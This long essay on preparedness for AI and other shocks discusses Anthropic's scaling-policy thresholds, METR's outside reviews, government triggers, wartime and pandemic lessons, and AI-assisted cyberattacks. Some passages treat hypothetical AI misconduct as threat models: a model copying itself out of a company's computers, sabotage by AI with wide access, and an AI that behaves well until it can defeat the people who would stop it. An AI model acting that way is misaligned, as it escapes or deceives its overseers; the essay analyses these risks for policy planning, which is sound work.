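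Waiting can also eliminate an option without anyone deciding to give it up. A company that delays replacing its encryption may get cheaper tools and better advice, but it cannot recall messages that others have already recorded. It can avoid some of this loss by first protecting the secrets it must keep longest and leaving routine traffic, where delay does less harm, until later.

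## Do the triggers adopted for advanced AI work?

The Environment Agency has nothing to gain from misreading sea levels, but AI companies have a conflict of interest. They decide which capabilities count as dangerous, test their own models for them, and lose time and money if they act on the results. The leading companies have published safety frameworks that describe how they will define, test for and respond to dangerous capabilities. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met one of the most important thresholds in its framework.

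### What the companies have promised

A typical framework names a dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur to make a biological weapon. The company tests new models for that capability and, if it finds it, must have certain safeguards working before going any further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels" and runs early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one.

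Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits these policies with clear internal triggers, named decision makers and firm promises to hold back a model that lacks the required safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. But in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced that promise with weaker ones. It argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

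For each threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, lists the measures the company plans to take whatever its rivals do. It separately lists measures that the company thinks every leading developer should take, but does not promise to take alone.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve existing filters, access controls and security | Make a strong case that neither use nor theft of the model makes a catastrophe much more likely |
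| AI replaces the rare experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection | Make the same case for well-funded groups |
| AI with wide access to sensitive systems could commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Publish the AI's capabilities and tendencies, and how the company monitors it | Make a strong case that the AI will not do this |
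| AI automates or dramatically speeds up research | Do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, and test models' behaviour | Make a strong case that covers top-tier states, malicious staff up to the chief executive, and the AI's own goals |

The two lists differ most in the last row. Anthropic expects to meet its recommended standard for known weapons and for sabotage. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk.

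### Deciding whether progress has doubled

Anthropic will treat the research threshold as met if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. This means progress at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

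Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, which is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9. At twice the rate, it would be multiplied by 81 (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity might not double the rate, because twice the work does not always bring twice the progress.

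The company had trouble applying the threshold well before November. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model without waiting for certainty, which was sensible when the result was unclear. In May METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and said it expected Anthropic to update the public version.

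Anthropic also changed the definition twice, in April and July. The July version excludes cases in which AI dramatically speeds up progress but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace flat. Anthropic reasons that such a trend need not lead to further acceleration. The argument is coherent, but the revision took effect just one week before the date covered by the next risk report. The change probably didn't affect the result, because the pace was rising.

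Anthropic published that report in August. According to SiliconANGLE, the company concluded that it had not met the threshold but was less confident of this than before. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that the company's best task-based tests no longer helped much because the models had reached the top of the scale.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public report with the private version that METR read. The public version described a large speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

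METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, progress at 1.97 times the normal rate would multiply effective computing power by about 76 in a year, compared with 81 at twice the normal rate. No important safety decision should depend on that difference, especially since *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range around METR's later estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3.

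When the error is this large, the outcome depends on what the company must do if it is unsure. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required it to make a positive case that its models were sufficiently far from a threshold, whereas the current policy treats the threshold as met if Anthropic determines that it is. If the older requirement had applied to the current threshold, Anthropic could hardly have argued in August that 1.97 was far from 2.

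In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

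### What happened when Anthropic met the threshold

Anthropic disclosed its decision in a document for investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner compares three versions of the same paragraph in that document. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models.

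A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Acting on a forecast can give more warning than waiting for test results. By the time test results show that research has sped up, the company has already done that research and may be using the resulting models to build their successors. But outsiders find a forecast harder to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

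METR thinks the threshold may already have been crossed by 15 July, nearly four months before Anthropic's statement of 10 November. If progress was twice as fast as before, that was almost eight months of progress at the old rate. But by April Anthropic had already started the security projects that its policy requires at this threshold, which shortened the lead time for at least one of its measures.

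The policy also calls for an "eyes on everything" system, in which Anthropic would keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. Anthropic also aims for its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to report them. In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and would publish more.

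Meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to pause. The company promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model over the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to delay until it matches their protections. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and nobody knows how safe the others are. Anthropic could still pause then, and says it would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer.

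Safeguards can also fail after a company has introduced them. Anthropic disclosed in August that one of the automated filters (classifiers) it uses against chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap that nobody had noticed earlier. The company had wrongly believed that the filter was already working. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of this risk, though only to "low".

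### How much an outside reviewer can check

METR's reviews gave the public a second opinion, but Anthropic controlled much of what METR could publish. In October, METR did a lighter review of the risk report's section on misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend), for which it saw only the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not remove anything, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

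METR's 11-week study of research speed-ups was much more thorough. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the danger worse, but the removal means readers have to trust METR's judgement.

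METR has some independence. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The timing suggests outside scrutiny may have helped, but Anthropic was already revising the paragraph before METR published.

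Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a risk report covers a model over the research threshold and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. The company's leaders or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, decide whether the omissions are that serious. Anthropic does not consider its newest released model to be over the threshold, so it is unclear whether its November decision makes these reviews compulsory. The trust can also request a review at any time.

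### Planning a joint response

Even if every company applied its framework perfectly, the frameworks would not cover how other organisations should respond to an accident. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but fails to improve itself further. The developer, cloud companies, operators of power and water systems, and several government agencies might all need to act, and none controls the others. Without a plan, they would have to explain their reasoning to one another for the first time during the emergency.

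Better prevention makes a serious failure less likely but does not remove the need for a plan. If safeguards stop 99 per cent of dangerous incidents, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 unrelated incidents gets through. Yet Mengesha argues that companies will invest too little in coping with failure, because they bear the costs of slowing down or keeping people on standby while everyone shares the benefits. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments on climate cooperation, players stopped contributing enough when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even though they all wanted to avoid it.

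Other fields have dealt with parts of the problem by agreeing on procedures in advance. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must report certain health threats within a fixed time. Nuclear authorities have a common scale for accidents, so they need not debate what the terms mean during one.

Mengesha proposes a similar "Scenario Response Registry" for AI. A public authority would describe a set of emergencies, and companies and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts, then test the plans in exercises. A company with a good plan could get access to public computing power or lighter regulation. A company could also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

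The bond is the weakest part of the proposal, because someone outside the company has to know that it has reached the trigger. That could be hard to establish, as with the factor of 1.97, which was calculated from a private report. Mengesha concedes that organisations might file impressive plans they cannot carry out. The exercises would expose some of these plans, and would be useful even if only a few companies and agencies took part. Mengesha's account of the frameworks is partly out of date, since it credits Anthropic with firmer promises than the company now makes. But Anthropic's weaker promises are a reason to want more joint planning among companies.

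### Triggers for governments

In RAND's April 2026 review of AI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues suggested two triggers for governments. One is AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. The other is AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners would have to revise any plan that assumed advanced AI was still a long way off.

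The second trigger may be close. Anthropic (September 2026) estimates that its AI led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which AI leads the company's research by mid-2027. Leading a task under human supervision is not quite the same as automating it, so officials would need to decide what counts as automation before the figure reached 50 per cent. The first trigger is harder to assess because METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours.

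Both RAND triggers would lead only to a reassessment. Sarma and colleagues recommend having contingency plans ready by then. They say safety measures should respond to what AI can do, while help for workers can wait for observed changes in jobs and productivity. They also warn that if advanced AI arrives within one to four years, much of this preparation may come too late.

The White House has used calendar dates as triggers. Under its Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Dates have an advantage over capability thresholds because nobody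 can dispute whether a date has arrived. But the auditors are due a month before the standards, and a date does not move if progress speeds up.

Congress is considering three stronger proposals, none of which had become law by early December. Transformer (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws. They differ in other respects:

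- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm to others from their models' unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

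Requiring approval before release suits dangers that come from the public using a model, such as help with weapons. It is poorly suited to automated research, because a company can use a model to build the next one without releasing either. Evaluators inside the company would have a better chance of noticing this.

However, most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. If AI progressed at twice the old rate, companies would make three years' worth of progress in that time. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, before these measures would begin. Officials would therefore have to start while AI was still far below the level that worried them. The regulator could shorten the delay by hiring evaluators and drafting standards before the rest of the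 law took effect.

### Who should be able to change a threshold

Anthropic's experience offers some good arguments for flexibility. Its first policy required stronger safeguards once a model could survive and copy itself on its own. By October 2024 the company had concluded that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not justify those safeguards, so it changed the policy to require further tests at that threshold instead. It also found that testing every three months left staff too little time to improve the tests, so it changed the interval to six months. Under a fixed rule, it would have had to keep putting effort into measures it no longer thought useful. Legislators who fixed a compute threshold had a similar problem when developers learned to get more capability from less compute.

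The argument about competition is harder to judge. If one company stops and its rivals do not, less careful developers may take the lead. But every company can make this argument, and if they all do, none will stop. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, while METR was finding that Anthropic's own models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Perhaps the company was unwilling to accept the disadvantages of slowing down alone, or perhaps doing so would have achieved little. Either way, this suggests that a voluntary trigger will not hold a company back when its competitors are close.

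Critics therefore want someone outside the companies to have the power to act. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the evidence that METR could not publish. Anthropic accepts much of this argument, and says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether they have done so. Until then, it wants to be able to revise its own thresholds.

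The companies' best examples, of tests that turned out to be badly designed, are good reasons to let someone revise a threshold, but they do not show that the company being tested should do it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The same two people decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, though the board and the trust must also approve if the company relies heavily on the argument that its rivals pose similar risks. A regulator could instead approve changes within a few weeks and require the company to treat a threshold as met while the evidence was unclear. This would leave room to correct a bad test, though a regulator with too few specialists might accept whatever the company proposed.

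## What is worth building before anyone knows which break will come?

Each threshold in an AI company's framework covers a specific danger, such as help with biological weapons or automated research. Staff can prepare for that danger in detail, but much of the work is wasted if a different one arises. Companies and governments can also build *general capacity*, meaning people, reserves, tools and powers that are useful against many shocks. General capacity and prevention share a budget, so planners have to decide how much to spend on each.

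### Prevention and recovery

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the two approaches their usual names. In *Anticipation versus resilience*, he uses *anticipation* to mean a central authority's efforts to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage, for example by banning certain drugs. *Resilience* is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared, for example through a biomedical industry that can create new drugs for new diseases. In *Searching for Safety*, he accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argues that resilience is usually better because people learn from their errors.

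Prevention is better than general capacity when people know which danger is coming and how to stop it affordably. In an invented example, a government has five units of money and a list of ten equally likely dangers, one of which will arrive and do 100 units of damage. Spending one unit on preventing a particular danger cuts the damage by 90 if that danger arrives. Spending all five on general capacity cuts the damage by 40 whichever danger arrives. If the government spends its money on preventing five of the dangers, it has an even chance of including the one that arrives, so it cuts the damage by 45 on average, slightly more than general capacity would.

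The list may be incomplete, however. If *u* is the chance that the danger is missing from the list, prevention saves 45 × (1 − *u*) on average and general capacity still saves 40, so general capacity is better if *u* is above about 11 per cent. Good information about the odds raises this threshold considerably. If the five dangers that the government prevents make up 80 per cent of the risk on the list, prevention saves 72 × (1 − *u*), and general capacity is better only if *u* is above 44 per cent.

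### How armies have recovered from surprise

Meir Finkel, an Israeli colonel, studied armies and reached a conclusion close to Wildavsky's. Marcus (2014), in a review of Finkel's *On Flexibility*, describes seven cases in which an army faced a surprise on the battlefield. The army recovered in four of them and failed to recover in three, including France in 1940. Finkel ranks overcoming the surprise and responding with a challenge of one's own as the best recovery, followed by neutralising the damage and merely reducing it.

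Finkel attributes recovery to several kinds of flexibility. An army needs a doctrine that allows for more than one way of fighting, and varied equipment, so that an enemy who defeats one weapon has not defeated them all. Its junior commanders must be used to acting on their own judgement, and it needs a quick way to pass on what they learn. An army that is weak in one of these can partly make up for it with the others. In 1973 Egyptian anti-tank weapons surprised Israeli tank units, which had little variety in their own weapons, but the Israeli commanders were used to improvising and changed tactics fairly quickly. Soviet troops in Afghanistan had a rigid doctrine and little freedom to depart from it, and they did not recover.

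One of the successes involved radar. In July 1943 British bombers began dropping strips of foil, known as chaff, that filled German radar screens with false echoes. German night fighters had relied on ground controllers, who used radar to guide each one to a bomber. On the first night, over Hamburg, the British lost only 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5 per cent.

The Germans turned to a method called Wild Boar, in which fighters gathered over the target city and looked for bombers by the light of fires, flares and searchlights, so the foil made little difference. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, a chapter of an official history, quotes a radar operator whose crew first tried this over Berlin that August. They saw about twenty bombers and shot down two, though they disliked fighting alone in a crowd of other aircraft. Early the next day, senior officers asked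 crews many questions about how it had gone.

When the British returned to Berlin eight nights later, they lost 47 of 622 aircraft, or 7.6 per cent. Bomber crews normally had to fly 30 operations. At a loss rate of 1.5 per cent, about 64 per cent of crews would survive all 30, but at 7.6 per cent only about 9 per cent would. After a third raid with losses of 6.3 per cent, the British commander stopped attacking Berlin until the longer nights of autumn and winter. According to Asher (2015), in *On Flexibility / Meir Finkel*, the Germans later built a receiver that homed in on the transmitters in the leading British aircraft.

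The Germans recovered in about a month, partly because a pilot named Hajo Herrmann had already tried the new method over Cologne in early July, three weeks before the foil appeared. Like the British radar stations of 1935, his trial was a small experiment outside the main plan.

Finkel's seven selected cases cannot show how often flexible armies recover, and the Germans still lost the war. Asher, a retired Israeli intelligence officer, also thinks Finkel's argument should not discourage armies from studying their enemies, because knowing an enemy's intentions prevents far more surprises than it causes. Finkel is more persuasive about what armies should do when they lack that knowledge.

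### The influenza plan

In 2019 people in Britain and abroad widely believed the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded that it was ill prepared and had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Hallett, 2024, *Module 1 report*).

The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and concerned influenza, although officials meant it to be flexible enough for other diseases. Putting influenza first was reasonable, since it had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. The planners assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5 per cent of those would die if no treatment worked. In a population of 67 million, that means 837,500 deaths. Their stated aim was to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks.

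So when officials called Britain well prepared, they meant that it could manage deaths on this scale, not prevent them. The planners assumed that nobody could contain a new virus. They did not mention suppression, which means cutting infections enough to make the epidemic shrink, and they expected the government to rely on voluntary advice. On 23 March 2020 ministers ordered people to stay at home, a policy whose consequences nobody in government had properly thought through before January that year.

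Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the inquiry that this doctrine was a much bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had been responsible for the strategy since July 2018 and had an obvious interest in blaming others for it. His argument still seems right, because some of what Britain lacked would have helped against many infections. Hallett criticises the lack of attention to a system that could expand in an emergency to test people, trace their contacts and isolate those infected. Health and social care also ran close to or beyond capacity in normal times, leaving few spare staff or beds.

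Britain was not ready even for influenza, the pandemic it had chosen to plan for. In 2016 officials held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe influenza outbreak. They concluded that Britain could not yet cope with one that hit the whole country at once, and the inquiry found that they did not learn from the exercise, according to The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. The inquiry also heard that Whitehall had kept the lessons secret from local government, as Peters reports in *Lloyd*, a news article on the hearings.

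Planning for the wrong virus only partly explains this. A detailed influenza plan could have left the country with laboratories, protective equipment and trained staff that were useful against Covid-19, but by Hallett's account it left "reams of documentation" and a strategy that ministers virtually abandoned when Covid-19 arrived. In July 2021 the government replaced its Pandemic Flu Readiness Board with one that covers a broad range of pandemics, which corrects the narrow focus. But a board adds little general capacity unless it also funds that capacity.

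### Tests and vaccines that carried over

South Korea had learned from a smaller failure. In 2015 a traveller brought in MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, and 38 people died among 186 confirmed cases. The country then changed its law so that regulators could quickly authorise new diagnostic tests in an emergency.

South Korea confirmed its first Covid-19 case on 20 January 2020. A week later officials asked companies to develop tests, and on 4 February the regulator authorised the first. By the middle of March, laboratories had tested more than 250,000 people. Britain, by contrast, stopped testing most people with symptoms outside hospital on 12 March.

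South Korea was partly lucky that its last serious outbreak had also been a coronavirus. But the emergency power did not depend on the type of virus, and laboratories can adapt the same equipment to detect almost any virus once they know its genetic sequence. Testing alone could not have contained the disease. South Korea also had contact tracers and legal powers to use personal data to find people who might have been exposed, and other countries might not accept that loss of privacy.

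Vaccine makers benefited from similarly adaptable technology. An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells temporary instructions for making a harmless part of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. For a new virus, developers can change the instructions and keep much of the rest. Scientists in China released the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. The company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design two days later, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, 65 days after the release. Britain began vaccinating the public on 8 December with an mRNA vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech.

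A platform like this improves the odds of getting a vaccine but doesn't guarantee one. The German company CureVac also used mRNA, but its first Covid-19 vaccine was only 48 per cent effective in the main trial. Even the fastest vaccine took 11 months to reach the public, so countries needed tests, hospital beds and protective equipment in the meantime.

Laboratories and vaccine platforms do not help when a power grid fails. General capacity helps only against a family of related shocks, so planners still have to choose which families to prepare for, though this is much easier than predicting the next virus.

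### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Money is already available for AI preparedness. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has promised $25 billion for "societal resilience", according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). The foundation's first announcement of a $25 billion commitment, in October 2025, also covered health research, so the amount for resilience may be much smaller.

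In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries should build resilience even if they care mainly about beating their rivals. Jackson expects "normal AI accidents", borrowing from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, because designers cannot foresee every way failures will combine. AI agents, which act on their own, are now entering many such systems. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies using AI had a mature way of governing agents.

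Jackson sets aside extinction and radical abundance and describes four futures between them. AI brings large benefits in all four, but the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption ranges from a small fraction of those benefits to far more than them. A country that develops advanced AI first gets a head start, but a rival that handles accidents better might still overtake it in total net benefit.

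In Jackson's illustration, the rival's costs are 5 per cent lower than the leader's. Suppose, with invented figures, that advanced AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and costs the leader 90, leaving 10. The rival's costs are then 85.5, leaving 14.5. If the rival starts two years later, its total net benefit passes the leader's about six and a half years after the leader began. But if AI costs the leader only 10 a year, the leader keeps 90 and the rival 90.5, and the rival needs 362 years to catch up. Resilience therefore gives a large competitive advantage only if the costs of AI are close to its benefits or above them. The calculation leaves out anything the leader does with its head start, such as improving its safeguards.

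Jackson proposes measures for everyone from individuals to national governments.

| Who would act | Example of a measure | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Keep some money in an account that no AI agent can reach | A little inconvenience |
| Companies | Limit how many orders an agent can place in an hour | Slower automation |
| Operators of power, water and communications | Keep a way to run the system without AI | Staff and equipment that are rarely used |
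| Data centres | Be able to shut down one customer's AI without cutting off the others | Tools that can tell customers' activity apart |
| State and local governments | Establish beforehand who may disconnect a facility in an emergency | Legal work and planning with local companies |
| National governments | Set liability and insurance rules and help displaced workers | Legislation and public money |

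Most of these measures work whether a criminal, a foreign government or a faulty agent caused the problem, which matters because investigators may need weeks to find the cause. They are also useful if AI progresses slowly, since hospitals and power companies need manual procedures for ordinary breakdowns too.

The ability to work without AI is probably the hardest to maintain, because it costs money every year and people lose skills they do not use. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than its operators can protect against the risks. Companies may also hesitate to pay for protection if a careless supplier or customer can still bring them down.

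### Institutions, early decisions and late changes of course

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to improve quickly and powerful models to remain widely available, but think people and organisations will change more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), two of them compared AI with electricity and the internet, which also transformed society.

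They want institutions to reform instead of resisting AI or being swept aside by it. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will be the bottleneck, so they want to know how regulators could make testing faster and more efficient. This work would help in any future where AI is useful but organisations limit how fast its benefits spread. Such reform takes years, so it would help much less if AI could do all white-collar work by 2028. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. METR's findings at Anthropic do not contradict this, since AI can speed up researchers without being able to replace them.

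William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more concerned with futures that leave no time for gradual reform. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments would then have to make a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse, for instance about new weapons, AI-enabled dictatorship, resources in space and the moral status of digital minds.

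MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that waiting for better AI to help solve these problems will not always work. Some may arrive before AI is good enough to help, and some opportunities may disappear early. For example, countries might agree to share power or resources while none of them knows who will lead, but the eventual leader would have less reason to accept the same terms. Preparing such agreements takes little money but a lot of political attention. If AI progresses slowly, most of that attention will have come decades too soon.

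The engineer Eric Drexler argues for preparing plans that governments could use when they finally decide to change course. A few specialists could keep such plans up to date at low cost, and leaders would not have to support them yet. The approach suits futures in which warnings persuade nobody until a crisis comes, but it works only if the crisis leaves enough time to act. A ready plan would save officials months of drafting, but they would still need inspectors, secure data centres and an international agreement. Whichever of these take longest to set up must be in place before governments change course.

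*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes a negotiated slowdown, which helps in futures where AI would otherwise improve too fast for anyone to make it safe. A slowdown could also give other preparations more time, because officials could safely wait until AI was closer to the dangerous level before acting.

A slowdown would delay AI's benefits for everyone, and rival governments would need a way to check that nobody was cheating, which gets harder as powerful models take less computation to train. If only careful countries slowed down, others could take the lead. But governments could develop inspection methods now, without first agreeing that a slowdown is necessary.

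### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

General capacity has been under test since the autumn of 2026, when attackers using AI agents became much more active. CyberScoop (November 2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate had risen to at least about eight times its spring level. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

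The British centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. If that is right, organisations needed to install software updates promptly, control who could log in and keep important systems separate, all standard advice before AI agents existed. They did not need to predict which model attackers would use, or when. This strongly supports building general capacity, though standard advice protects only the organisations that follow it.

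Cheaper attacks also raise the standard a defence has to meet. Suppose a company faces 100 attempts a month and stops 95, so five succeed. If the attempts rise to 800 and it still stops 95 per cent, 40 will succeed. To keep the number at five, it must stop about 99.4 per cent. When some attacks are bound to get through, a company also needs backups and a rehearsed way to isolate damaged systems.

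Jackson recommended stronger cyber defences for companies and infrastructure in July, before attacks increased. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026). The recommended defences would have helped, but they take time to install. An operator that cannot easily replace its old equipment or switch it off for repairs may need years to catch up, while attackers can switch to a better AI model in a day.

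These attacks are a fairly easy test, because they use familiar methods and most victims can recover. An AI system that found new weaknesses in widely used software would be harder to stop with standard precautions, but backups and manual procedures would still help organisations recover.

### Harm that cannot be undone

People can recover only if enough of them survive and are still free to act. If advanced AI killed everyone, or gave one group permanent control, nobody could use the lessons of that failure to try again. This is the main objection to relying on resilience for AI. If a quarter of the possible dangers in the earlier calculation are irreversible, general capacity saves nothing against those, and its average saving falls from 40 to 30. It is then better than prevention only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the danger is missing from the list, up from one in nine.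 This still overstates the value of resilience, because it counts extinction as 100 units of damage, the same as any other danger.

Wildavsky's preference for learning from error also assumes people can withdraw an experiment that goes wrong. AEI, an American think tank, draws on Wildavsky to argue that parts of a system must face risks if the whole is to become resilient, and concludes that open-source AI is a cornerstone of safety. Open models let many people find faults and build defences. But a developer cannot recall a model that others have downloaded, so releasing one is a poor example of reversible trial and error.

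Defenders of resilience have two good replies. First, prevention can also fail, and nobody can plan to prevent a danger that nobody has thought of. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, found resilience about as suitable for such threats as the analysis and management of risk. Second, many disasters become irreversible only in stages. An engineered virus has to spread from person to person, so fast testing and stocks of protective equipment could keep an outbreak from becoming a catastrophe. Jackson similarly suggests that moderate AI accidents may be steps towards extreme ones and could give people an early chance to act.

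This works well for pandemics and for most cyberattacks. It is much less convincing for an AI system that behaves well until it can defeat the people who would stop it, because there might be no smaller failures to learn from. Kapoor and colleagues treat alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, as one of many defences. For this danger, alignment matters far more than manual backups do.

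Some general capacity, however, can be used before damage occurs. A regulator with skilled evaluators inside an AI company and the legal power to halt a training run does not need to know in advance whether the problem will be sabotage, stolen software or help with weapons. Local officials who have already agreed with a data centre how to disconnect one customer could use the same procedure for a faulty trading agent or a model that was copying itself. If irreversible harm is a serious possibility, governments should probably build this kind of capacity first. Much of it depends on legislation and scarce specialists, which are hard to obtain quickly in an emergency.

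## Does preparing for disruption pay?

Evaluators, spare laboratories and manual backups cost money every year, and in most years the emergency that would justify them does not happen. This makes it hard to tell whether they are worth it. If one company in twenty had a serious disruption in a decade, a study of 70 companies would include only three or four that did. Researchers therefore tend to measure something more common, such as ordinary profits or the choices people make after an exercise. Historians can study real disruptions, but they have few cases and already know how each one ended.

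### Companies that look ahead

Many large companies employ people to spot changes in technology and markets and work out how to respond, a practice known as corporate foresight. The main long-run study of whether it pays is Rohrbeck and Kum's *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (2018). In autumn 2008 they sent 467 European multinationals a questionnaire about their foresight and how complex and volatile their markets were. They got usable answers from 83.

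Rohrbeck and Kum scored each company's foresight, and its need for foresight, from one to four. They called a company "vigilant" if the two scores matched, as they did for 36 per cent of companies. Another 48 per cent had less foresight than they needed in their markets, and 16 per cent had more.

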